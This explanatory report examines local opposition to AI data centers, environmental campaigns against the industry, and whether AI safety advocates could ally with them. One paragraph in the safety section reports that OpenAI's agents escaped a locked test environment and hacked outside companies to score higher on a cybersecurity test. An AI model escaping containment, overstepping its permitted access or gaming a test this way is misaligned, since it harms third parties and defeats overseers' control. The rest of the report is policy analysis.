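# Data Center Opponents and Environmental Groups as Possible Allies of AI Safety Advocates

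## Data centers, AI safety advocates and what an alliance would mean

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses the computers companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Residents in most US states now fight the construction of new ones over electricity bills, water, noise and land, and environmental organizations campaign against the industry's energy use. AI safety advocates worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they want governments to regulate the most capable models, developers to slow down, or both. All three groups are at odds with the same few companies, and some safety advocates see the residents and environmentalists as allies. Others think the groups' aims differ too much, or that joining their campaigns would do harm.

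### What a data center is

Data centers are older than the AI boom, and every website and email account depends on one. The US has over 5,400 of the nearly 12,000 data centers worldwide, according to *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, a policy brief for the Rockefeller Institute of Government (Scott, 2026), though counts vary because "data center" has no standard definition.

A data center holds rows of server racks. General computing runs on central processing units, while generative AI needs graphics processing units, or GPUs, which carry out huge numbers of calculations at the same time. The servers are supported by fiber-optic cables, batteries and backup generators for power cuts, and a cooling system that runs constantly because the chips give off intense heat. Neighbors are more likely to notice this supporting equipment than the computers, through its noise, the water that evaporates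 from some cooling systems, and the load on the local grid.

Developers and utilities describe a data center by the rate at which it uses electricity, in megawatts (MW). Kilowatt-hours, the unit on a household bill, measure the total used over a month or a year. The average American household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, according to *Use of energy explained* from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. A data center that draws one megawatt continuously for a year uses 8.76 million kilowatt-hours, as much as about 830 such homes. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, enough for about 830,000 homes.

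A traditional data center draws 10 to 25 MW. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts large AI sites at more than 100 MW, as much electricity as 100,000 households use. It puts the largest site under construction at the equivalent of 2 million households, which implies roughly 2 GW. Scott equates 100 MW with 81,000 American homes. The two household figures probably differ because they assume different typical households. Scott's also assumes the site runs at full power around the clock, so it is closer to a maximum than to a typical year's use. The equipment is also getting denser. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a single rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the peak demand of 65 households by 2027.

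### Training and inference

Companies use this computing capacity, or compute, for two kinds of work. The first is training, which produces a model. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers. During training, thousands of GPUs process vast amounts of text, images or code and repeatedly adjust those numbers to improve the model's outputs. The GPUs have to exchange results constantly, so developers tend to put them close together on very large campuses.

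Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Each reply takes little computing, but millions of people send requests all day, and developers can spread that work over many sites. Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI and often corrects false claims about data centers, thinks frontier training (training the most capable current models) happens at perhaps a dozen campuses. If he is right, most of the data centers that residents argue about are used for something else, although the same GPUs can often handle both training and inference.

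AI developers want more compute for both training models and running them (inference). When Anthropic turned to Elon Musk for extra capacity, it said the deal would help Claude subscribers who had been complaining about usage limits, according to Fortune's *Big Tech will spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year* (2026). Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable, so a company with less compute than its rivals expects to end up with worse models. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that this was expected to rise by another 75% in 2026, to roughly $700 billion. Electricity demand from data centers grew by 17% in 2025, compared with 3% for electricity demand worldwide.

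### What AI safety advocates fear, and what they ask for

Masley lists four fairly standard dangers of advanced AI. People could use it as a weapon. Society could come to depend on automated processes that nobody can understand. A small group could use AI to lock in a totalitarian government. AI systems could develop their own goals and override human ones. He does not claim to know how likely any of these is, and he points out that informed people disagree about all of them.

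An incident in July 2026 was an example of the last danger. OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that pursue a goal with little supervision, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies. They did it to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

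Safety advocates ask for rules on models, a slower pace of AI development, or, in many cases, both. The rules might, for example, require a developer to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan, report incidents, or get approval before release. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety also urged developers to coordinate on pacing, and described such coordination as probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

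The best-known request for a slower pace came from inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They argued that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing the work of building better AI systems, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Governments and companies might need to slow development to give themselves more time, but the signers argued that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to make all of them slow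 down together.

The number of signers later passed 1,300, according to *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank. They read the signed text as implicitly claiming that full automation of AI research is near, that it would be dangerous, and that an option to slow it down is a good way to deal with the danger. A reader can accept the first two claims and doubt the third. Gold (2026) quoted supportive statements from OpenAI and Anthropic in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

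The signers want the ability to slow down but did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, made a much stronger request in an open letter, reprinted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The letter's more than 50,000 signatories want to prohibit superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it.

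Neither text mentions data centers, electricity or land. A person could sign *Pacing the Frontier* and still want data centers built at full speed. Amodei's company was looking for more computing capacity two months before he signed.

### Three grades of cooperation

So far there is not much of an alliance. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, notes that little unites the communities that protest against data centers and the researchers who write about the far future of AI. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that almost no major AI safety organization has done any coalition-building, and that until recently its author knew of only one exception, the protest group PauseAI.

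"Alliance" can also mean different things, which a hypothetical case helps to separate. Suppose a developer wants to build a 200 MW data center at the edge of a small town. Residents worry about noise from the fans and generators, and the town council rejects the project.

In the loosest kind of cooperation, the two groups separately oppose the same project. A safety group that wants fewer data centers speaks at the hearing or pays for a lawyer, but it does so for its own reasons, and neither group promises the other anything. If the developer then offers quieter fans and a sound wall, the residents can accept the deal and the council can approve the project, and the safety group has no grounds to complain about the residents.

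To make joint demands, the residents and the safety group must agree before the vote to push for both a noise limit for the town and compulsory safety tests for frontier models. A town council has power over land use but not over AI models, so the demand for tests has to go to the state legislature or to Congress. If the residents get quieter fans first, they have what they wanted, but the agreement obliges them to hold out for safety tests, which were never their own concern. Likewise, if the legislature passes the testing law while the fans are still loud, the safety group must keep pushing for the noise limit.

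When the groups merge their aims, they do not need to bargain. The residents now fear advanced AI themselves, and the safety group now considers the noise wrong in itself. The residents would still oppose a data center with quieter fans if it were going to train frontier models, and the safety group would oppose a loud one even if it only stored hospital records.

Some political proposals already combine the two groups' demands. The moratorium bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez combines federal review of AI products before release with protections for electricity bills, the environment and local consent, as Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026) describes. After the 2026 midterm elections, Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC allied with the Democrats, sent a memo urging the party's members of Congress to campaign on accountability for AI and for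 data centers together. Holzman interviewed the group's Shaunna Thomas about the memo in *How to Channel Voters’ Anxieties About Data Centers*.

Merging the movements is harder, even among people who all distrust the AI companies. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) treat local opposition as a starting point for regulating and taxing AI, but their concern is the concentration of wealth and power in a few firms. They regard the AI companies' talk of safety as mostly marketing, and they want campaigns to drop the subject of superintelligence. Such writers could join safety advocates in demanding state regulation, but they could hardly share the advocates' aim.

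### The argument and its premises

The case for an alliance rests on five premises.

1. Opponents of data centers can stop projects.
2. Stopped projects slow the training of frontier models.
3. Opponents would not settle for terms that leave training untouched.
4. The opponents' supporters also want AI models regulated.
5. For AI safety advocates, the gains of joining exceed the costs.

Data center opponents had won about 100 local moratoriums (temporary legal halts to permits or construction) and blocked or delayed billions of dollars' worth of projects by June 2026, according to Garofalo and Adelson's *What a Data Center Moratorium Can Buy*. Schneier and Sanders argue that these victories came mostly against early, speculative proposals. They cite Saline township in Michigan, where local officials voted against a site backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued, forced a settlement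 and went ahead.

The second premise depends on what happens after a town refuses a data center. If the developer in the hypothetical town builds the same thing two counties away, the world ends up with the same amount of compute. If the data center was meant for inference, blocking it may make AI slower or more expensive for users while training continues elsewhere. Masley expects both outcomes, and thinks that restrictions short of a national moratorium with strong export controls would not slow AI progress much.

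The third is that some opponents could be satisfied by concessions, such as quieter fans, that do nothing to limit AI development. Garofalo and Adelson, who favor moratoriums, want time to decide on tax breaks, who pays for power and water infrastructure, and how the public takes part in choosing sites. A state could settle all of these issues without affecting AI training. Other opponents reject any deal with the industry. More than 100 climate and social justice groups attacked a foundation's private talks with technology companies about guardrails for construction. Willson, in *‘Backroom conversations’ derail data center group*, describes the dispute as one between negotiating with the industry and fighting development outright.

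For the fourth, the evidence so far comes from polls and focus groups, and people interpret it differently. Masley notes that when opponents can give their reasons in their own words, very few write anything that resembles a safety advocate's concern. Thomas reports that the voters her group studied were most opposed to data centers built specifically for AI. Both could be right, because someone may dislike AI intensely and still have no view about safety tests for models.

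The last premise compares an alliance's gains with its costs, and judging it requires a view of the other four premises, which largely determine the gains. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* presents the attraction of an alliance by arguing that people worried about extinction raised the alarm before they had a broad coalition to turn public anger into political action. The costs Masley fears include a loss of credibility if safety advocates go along with false statistics, and voters seeing no need for a second bill because they feel that a moratorium has dealt with AI.

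Two arguments draw on this list. The compute argument holds that fewer data centers would slow frontier AI. Noahpinion, in *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, accepts a long-run form of it, that limits on the physical resources for AI would be a good thing, but expects a few state bans to have no effect on AI progress. The compute argument needs premises 1, 2, 3 and 5. If opponents cannot stop projects, or the stopped projects do not matter for training, frontier AI does not slow. If opponents settle for cheap power and a sound wall, the campus still opens. And if the costs exceed the gains, safety advocates should not join even a successful campaign. The argument does not need premise 4, because a training campus can be blocked whether or not its neighbors have thought about regulating models.

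The political argument is that the movement would add support for regulating AI models, even if it slows nothing itself. *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, makes a version of this argument in which a moratorium is leverage for democratic control of AI and not the goal. The argument does not require premise 2, because even when a project moves to another state, a legislator in the first state may have learned that voters care about AI. It does require premises 4 and 5, since without premise 4 the movement would have no support to add.

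Premises 1 and 3 still hold in a weaker form. Opponents who can delay a project have bargaining power even if the developer later builds elsewhere. Whether they settle over one site matters less than whether they keep pressing for rules on AI models afterwards.

The two arguments also require different levels of cooperation. For the compute argument, safety advocates and residents can work in parallel, because residents only need to keep opposing data centers. For the political argument, safety advocates would normally need at least joint demands with residents, because a town's anger about noise won't lead to a law on model testing unless the demands include one.

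## Local resistance to data centers: its size, tactics and politics

Opponents of data centers have stopped some projects, and the number is rising. Heatmap Pro, the data service of the climate news site Heatmap, counted two American projects that developers cancelled because of local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). The total amount of construction that opponents prevent is much harder to estimate, because the trackers count different things and a developer who withdraws from one site sometimes applies again nearby.

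### What the trackers count

The most widely quoted tracker, Data Center Watch, is a project of 10a Labs, a firm that does research for AI and technology companies. Its analysts search local news, government filings, petitions and social media, partly with language models, as the engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) points out. They sell the full reports, probably to developers and investors who want to know where a project might face opposition.

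The first of these reports, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, listed 142 groups in 24 states. The number had reached 396 by the end of 2025 and 833, in 49 states, by the end of March 2026 (Rogelberg, *Data center hate is snowballing*, 2026). Some of the early growth may come from a wider search, since the first report covered only the 28 states where the biggest technology companies had large projects in planning or development. The definition of opposition is also broad enough to include people who fight a power line that a data center would need, and people who want new taxes or rules for data centers but might accept one on the right terms.

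The number of disrupted projects grew along with the number of opposition groups. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), although Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives both $152 billion and $156 billion for that year. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 disrupted projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Fortune reports more than 20 cancellations in the same quarter, so most of the 75 were probably delays.

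The next quarter, April to June, was calmer. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports 843 opposition groups, only ten more than in March. The dollar values fluctuate partly because a few enormous projects dominate them. In the second quarter of 2025, just 20 projects accounted for $98 billion, according to The Decoder's *Local resistance blocks $98 billion in AI data center projects*.

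Data Center Watch calls a project blocked when a local authority refuses a permit or the developer withdraws in the face of opposition. If the developer later proposes something similar at a different site nearby, Data Center Watch counts it as a new project and still counts the old one as blocked. Under this rule, the $18 billion in blocked projects in its first report includes a single $14 billion project in Arizona by the developer Tract, which announced a similar one in the same area three months later.

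Exponent criticized the report for including such cases and claimed that local groups had not opposed several of the large blocked projects. That claim looks mistaken, because all six blocked entries describe objections from residents. Exponent supports it by quoting the rule about nearby sites, which doesn't concern whether anyone objected.

The other $46 billion in the first report was for delayed projects, and some delays were much more serious than others. In Santa Clara, California, the city council approved a data center five months after the planning commission had refused it. In Prince William County, Virginia, lawsuits had put the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway project in doubt. Data Center Watch also warns against blaming delays on opposition alone, since power supply, permits and the market hold up projects too.

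Heatmap Pro counts only cancellations, which avoids the question of what a delay means, but its dollar totals are even larger. In the first nine months of 2026, developers cancelled at least $260 billion of projects after sustained local opposition, about half of it from July through September, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives an estimate of $64 billion halted in the third quarter, about half of Heatmap's figure for that quarter. Heatmap considers its total an undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose a planned investment.

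Industrial Info Resources lists 186 delayed or cancelled projects among those due to start construction from 2025 to 2027. Its count is not limited to projects facing local opposition. The list has far more projects than Data Center Watch found in 2025, yet their combined value is only $97.7 billion. Because the estimates differ so much, the number of projects is a safer guide than their dollar value.

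By Heatmap's count, about half of the data center projects that met local backlash in 2026 were canceled. Many projects meet no backlash. In an earlier Heatmap count that Gizmodo reported, residents or activists were contesting at least 99 of 770 planned data centers, or about one in eight.

Local resistance has not visibly shrunk the national build-out so far. The number of planned and operating projects nearly tripled between March and August 2026, according to Construction Dive (2026), although a count that includes plans can rise just because developers propose speculative projects. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totaling 2.3 GW, while companies expected to bring 38 GW online by 2027. CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback* reports a larger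 effect: the projects that Heatmap Pro recorded as cancelled in 2025 would have used 4.7 GW. Both figures could be right, because some towns pass bans before any developer has applied and many developers withdraw without a ban.

Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, argue that local opposition mostly hurts smaller firms that need new sites. They argue that the big operators have little to fear from it, because these companies prefer to expand campuses they already own and their main bottleneck is connecting to the power grid. They wrote in February 2026, before most of that year's cancellations. Since then, American banks have started to look more closely at local support and permits before they lend, according to the Swedish business article *Motståndet mot datacenter växer* (Dagens PS). If banks keep doing this, opposition could also stop projects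 before they reach a public hearing.

### How residents stop a project

Residents first have to find out about the project. Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, which can hide the company's name or the terms of a tax break. Residents can file public records requests for government documents, such as officials' emails with the developer, and can sue if the town withholds them. Some states have now restricted the agreements, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). In some places secrecy no longer helps developers much, because a rumor of a data center is enough to start a campaign.

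Opponents usually have the most power over zoning decisions. Local governments divide land into zones and limit how each can be used, so a developer that wants to build on farmland, for example, may have to ask for rezoning. A planning commission typically holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and then an elected council or county board decides. Residents fill the hearings, collect signatures and make clear that they will remember the vote. In Wake County, North Carolina, a developer withdrew its rezoning application for a 250 MW campus after protests and petitions, though it blamed a delay caused by changes to the zoning rules.

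A council can also block a data center by changing the list of permitted uses. New Brunswick, New Jersey, did this to a small project in February 2026, less than two weeks after the proposal became public. More than 300 people crowded into a room for 80, and the council voted unanimously to remove data centers from the redevelopment plan and restore a public park, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). Peculiar, Missouri, stopped a $1.5 billion project in 2024 by removing data centers from its zoning ordinance.

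Opponents are much weaker where the rules permit data centers "by right," because the developer needs no discretionary vote. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has a great many data centers, recently ended by-right approval for new ones.

Opponents can still fight a data center after it wins a zoning vote, because it also needs water, electricity and a detailed site plan. In Fairfax County, Virginia, the county board gave initial approval to a data center near the Bren Mar neighborhood. Neighbors then opposed the substation and transmission lines it needed, which required a decision from the state's utility regulator. Clark and Halsey report that Amazon withdrew from a project in Tucson, Arizona, after local objections to how much water its cooling system would use.

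Lawsuits delay the developer even when opponents lose. A judge dismissed one challenge to the Digital Gateway in October 2024, but the plaintiffs appealed, and the project was still on hold in March 2025. Miquel Vila, the lead researcher at Data Center Watch, told Rogelberg that he expects more of these fights to move to court. Developers and landowners can sue too, as the settlement in Saline township showed.

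If officials approve a project anyway, residents can try to replace them. Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials in June 2023 for supporting a $100 million data center, and the new board cancelled it the next month.

### Warrenton, Buckeye and Harwood

The fight over an Amazon data center in Warrenton, Virginia, involved nearly all of these methods. Amazon proposed a 220,000-square-foot building on 42 acres. In 2023 more than 500 people came to a town council meeting, and nearly 130 spoke against the plan. The town went ahead, and a local group, Citizens for Fauquier County, sued over the project's special use permit, which allows a use that zoning permits only case by case. The group also sued over emails the town had withheld.

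Town staff approved the site plan in April 2024, with 27 conditions. The group tried to go to the local board of zoning appeals, but the town at first blocked the appeal. From 2023 on, every council member who had supported the project lost re-election, the last in November 2024. A court also ordered the project paused for at least a year.

By March 2025, after about two years of organizing, opponents of the project had delayed it and held every council seat. Amazon had not withdrawn, and Data Center Watch recorded no replacement site.

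Tract's $14 billion project in Buckeye and Goodyear, Arizona, ended more quickly. The land needed rezoning, and residents objected to the height of the buildings, the noise and the strain on local resources. Tract withdrew in May 2024. In August it announced a similar project near the airport in the Buckeye area, this time after talking to the authorities and winning the mayor's support. The neighbors of the original site got what they wanted, but if Tract builds the new project, they will only have moved the data center.

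Speed and official support can defeat opponents. The developer Applied Digital first considered Fargo, North Dakota, then abruptly chose Harwood, a town of roughly 800 people just outside it. Residents learned of the plan in September 2025, and construction began less than a month later. Thornton and Ford report in *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres* that a group called Voices of Harwood then petitioned for a ballot measure to slow industrial developments. It needed 40 signatures and collected 91 in three days.

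The mayor and the chamber of commerce campaigned against the measure. One councilman argued that Applied Digital might respond by taking its land out of the town, which would put Harwood's tax revenue at risk. About three-quarters of voters rejected the measure in November 2026. The data center was on schedule to reach full capacity in 2027.

Two foreign cases suggest that delay can be enough to stop or change a project, even against the largest companies. Apple announced an €850 million data center near Athenry, Ireland, in 2015 and obtained planning permission. Two objectors challenged it in court, lost in the High Court in 2017, and appealed. Apple gave up in May 2018, citing delays in the approval process, though it did build a similar data center in Denmark that it had announced at the same time. In Chile, residents of the Santiago district of Cerrillos fought a Google data center that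 would have used local groundwater for cooling. An environmental court partly reversed the permit in February 2024, and Google later said it would restart the process with an air-cooled design, which would use less water.

### Who takes part

Organized opposition began early in Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state. Homeowners in Prince William County joined with the Piedmont Environmental Council, the Sierra Club and the National Parks Conservation Association to form the Virginia Data Center Reform Coalition (Route Fifty, *Report highlights community pushback stalling $64 billion in data center development nationwide*, 2025). By early 2025 the coalition was coordinating 41 organizations. The homeowners knew the local officials, and the established groups had staff, lobbyists and money for lawsuits.

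Most groups elsewhere started with much less. Data Center Watch describes the typical one as a handful of residents with no legal structure who organize on social media against a single proposal. Many live in rural areas where the industry is new.

In Box Elder County, Utah, where Donald Trump won nearly 80% of the vote in 2024, conservative residents are fighting a 40,000-acre data center project over its tax breaks, electricity use and effect on the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Voters in left-leaning Monterey Park, California, permanently banned data centers to protect air quality, drinking water and public health. Teirstein and Yoder use these two places in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* to show how much the motives vary. Data Center Watch's first report found that 55% of the officials who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts were Republicans and 45% were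 Democrats.

Another of the movement's starting points was Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) places their campaign in a longer struggle over who has to live next to polluting industry and who has a say in where it goes. These activists care a great deal about where a rejected project ends up, because a developer turned away by a rural county may then choose a poorer neighborhood with less power to refuse.

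Farmers and tribal nations also take part, though there is less evidence about them. Residents often mention the loss of farmland. In King George County, Virginia, the board voted to reconsider the rezoning of more than 500 acres of Amazon's land, which could return it to agricultural use. A leader of the Indigenous environmental group Honor the Earth credits its campaigns with several tribal bans and moratoriums, according to City Journal, a conservative magazine hostile to the movement.

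National organizations joined later, including Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the NAACP, which have backed a coalition of 500 groups against unrestricted construction. City Journal emphasizes the left-wing organizers. These include the Democratic Socialists of America, who see data centers as a place to confront the power of billionaires, and activists who object to the use of computing for immigration enforcement. Some want the public to own the electric utilities. A Utah conservative who opposes a tax break can join these organizers in opposing a particular data center while disagreeing with them about most other issues.

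Most opponents sign petitions and speak at hearings, but City Journal reports that one activist called for burning data centers down and that another seemed to justify a shooting at a city council member's home.

The industry's supporters have suggested that the movement is artificial, and Kevin O'Leary, the investor behind the Box Elder project, claimed that national groups were receiving Chinese money. Experts told Rogelberg that the opposition is organic and that there is little evidence of Chinese interference. According to Fortune (2026), only 8% of Americans who say they oppose data centers live near one. Some of the others may live near a proposed site, but many have no particular building to fight, so better fans or a sound wall at a data center elsewhere would not benefit them.

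Alex Beauchamp of Food and Water Watch, an environmental group, worries that the cross-party support will not last. He remembers that many Republicans were angry at first about fracking, the extraction of gas by forcing water into underground rock. After New York banned fracking in 2014, he expected other states to follow, but fossil fuel lobbyists and Republican officials made the issue partisan, and only five states have a ban today.

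### What happened to officials and candidates

Before the 2026 midterms, the clearest cases of officials losing their seats over data centers were local, as in Warrenton and Cascade Locks, where a data center was plainly the main issue. Data centers also came up in larger races in 2025, including Georgia's utility commission race, but in its September briefing Data Center Watch found only limited evidence that a candidate's position on them consistently decides elections.

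After the November 2026 midterms, opponents of data centers could cite much more electoral success. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Republican senator Jon Husted by 50% to 45.1% after advertisements called Husted "the face of data centers," according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). In Texas, Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate halt to new data centers. Voters also approved nearly all of the 40 or so local ballot measures to restrict data centers, many of which citizens had initiated. One campaign group claims that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

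Abbott's defeat is an awkward example for anyone trying to change politicians' minds, because it suggests that those who change their position late may get no credit from voters who already care about the issue. He had called Texas the future "epicenter of AI development," then announced during the campaign that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centers. Hinojosa dismissed this as a pause "in name only," and the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin describe similar late reversals by other Republicans, including Ken Paxton, who lost the Texas Senate race.

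It is still uncertain how many votes the data center issue changed. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called data centers a crucial or major factor, but the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. Democrats also did well across the country. In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress and six winning governors who had backed moratoriums. They do not count the moratorium supporters who lost, so their list cannot show whether the position helped. Keith Durkin, who directs a public policy institute at Ohio Northern University, warned against reading too much into the results.

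Republican campaign staff thought data centers were hurting the party before anyone had voted. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which the party's Senate committee called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck." The committee predicted that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians across the country would refuse to have anything to do with new ones. He lost, and data centers got much of the blame. Council members facing a rezoning vote may act on that explanation before political scientists establish whether it is correct.

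## What environmental organizations want from the AI industry

Environmental organizations disagree about whether companies should build AI data centers. Food & Water Watch wants a national halt to construction. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, represents the NAACP, a civil rights organization, in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's xAI over gas turbines that run without air permits. Climate Power, a clean energy advocacy group, wants data centers to run on wind and solar power.

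These groups would react differently to a campus that trains frontier models and runs entirely on new clean power. Food & Water Watch would oppose it, the NAACP's lawyers would have no turbines to sue over, and Climate Power would probably welcome it.

### A halt to construction

In December 2025 more than 230 organizations, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, asked Congress for a moratorium on approving and building new data centers, according to Food & Water Watch's *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025). In an open letter, Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), they objected to the industry's use of electricity and water, its fossil fuel pollution, rising electricity bills and job losses. They wanted the moratorium to last until "adequate regulations" were in place, but didn't specify what those would be.

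Many of the signers were already fighting other energy projects. Some oppose fracking or gas pipelines, and at least half a dozen oppose nuclear power or nuclear waste, including the Ohio Nuclear Free Network and Nuclear Watch South. The NAACP, SELC, Climate Power and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), one of the country's best-known environmental groups, did not sign.

By June 2026 the number of signers had more than doubled, and a second letter from more than 520 organizations asked for a halt only to new hyperscale data centers. That still covers any campus large enough to train frontier models. A national coalition started the same day to share money, staff and members with local campaigns. The groups now have a bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez to support, but they have not won a national halt.

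If Congress passed a moratorium, the signers might disagree about when to end it. In Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), the group's organizing director, Emily Wurth, said the country should consider "not how, but if" the industry can operate responsibly. Third Act, a climate group for older Americans that also joined the campaign, wants time "to get it right," which suggests good enough rules would satisfy it.

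Either version of the moratorium would ban the clean-powered training campus, because neither makes an exception for clean power. Once Congress passed the regulations, some signers might accept the campus, and others would probably keep fighting it.

### AI Now's toolkit

The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the big technology companies, has worked out in much more detail what governments could do. Kate Brennan and Alli Finn wrote its policy toolkit for local organizers and lawmakers. *The Need for Transformative, North Star Policy* describes the toolkit's main purpose as "stopping, slowing, and restricting rampant data center development." Brennan and Finn consulted Food & Water Watch, two state chapters of the Sierra Club, and Memphis Community Against Pollution, which is fighting xAI.

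The AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions* recommends that local governments ban data centers or pause their construction. Where the law does not allow a ban, they can reject proposals that conflict with local plans for water, energy or public health. They can also issue conditional permits and revoke them if the operator breaks the conditions. The paper also recommends noise limits, fewer tax breaks and public disclosure of deals that developers prefer to keep secret. The institute wants states to pass their own moratoriums and to protect the households and businesses that pay regulated electricity prices.

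The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* proposes a temporary national halt to give local governments, states and utility regulators time to write rules. Under the proposal, any federal rules would have to let states and towns adopt stricter ones. AI Now also wants Congress to prevent fossil fuel expansion for AI data centers, keep those data centers off federal land and refuse to bail out AI companies.

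AI Now is wary of community benefits agreements, contracts in which a developer promises residents money, jobs or other benefits. Each contract covers only one project, and AI Now warns that a few residents can trade away everyone's bargaining power. A town that follows this advice is less likely to accept a data center in exchange for small concessions such as quieter fans. But a rich developer could meet many of the toolkit's conditions, such as limits on noise and water use.

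Clean electricity would address only some of AI Now's objections to a training campus, because AI Now also objects to the tax breaks and the concentration of corporate power. It also accepts fewer energy sources than some climate groups do, since it lists the reopening of nuclear plants for data centers alongside new gas plants and coal plants that stay open longer.

### The xAI turbines in Memphis and Southaven

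The best-known legal fight is over xAI's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis. The site is the primary training facility for xAI's Grok-4 model, according to The Center Square's *NAACP sues xAI over air pollution near Memphis data center*. The company, now part of SpaceX and also known as SpaceXAI, plans to install about 860,000 Nvidia GPUs across its Colossus buildings.

The dispute began at an earlier data center, Colossus 1. The Memphis chamber of commerce announced it without warning in June 2024, and xAI began running gas turbines there under an exemption that allowed them to operate for 364 days without a permit. In June 2025, the NAACP gave notice that it intended to sue. By then xAI had applied for permits for 15 turbines, while SELC said there were as many as 35. The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company* reports SELC's claim that nearby residents already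 faced four times the national average cancer risk. That figure describes the existing risk in an industrial area, not the risk added by the turbines.

xAI later removed 20 turbines and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The opponents had won a real reduction, and Colossus 1 stayed open.

xAI put the gas plant for Colossus 2 about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines would need no air permits because they would stay on flatbed trailers, making them "mobile" and "temporary". xAI installed at least 27 of them between August and December, totaling at least 495 MW, according to the complaint described in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). Trailer-mounted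 turbines can start running quickly, while the wait for some large gas turbines is now over five years.

The exemption affects how much the turbines pollute. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a company normally needs a permit before it builds a large fixed source of pollution, and the permit process determines which pollution controls are the best available. The NAACP argues that xAI avoided that decision for all 27 turbines by never applying.

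The federal Environmental Protection Agency contradicted the state's view in January 2026. In March, Mississippi issued a permit for a permanent gas plant on the site. The NAACP and two other groups appealed that permit in April, and five days later the NAACP sued over the temporary turbines. xAI kept adding turbines and had 46 by May, according to Gizmodo, and 57 by June, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). By October there were 69.

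The NAACP estimates that each year the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, a carcinogen. Later estimates put the plant's potential emissions at more than 5,000, 400 and 47 tons, an increase roughly in proportion to the growth from 27 turbines to 69. The NAACP links these pollutants to asthma, heart disease, cancer and early death. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP, reports in *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution* that some homes are within a mile of the turbines and six schools are within two miles.

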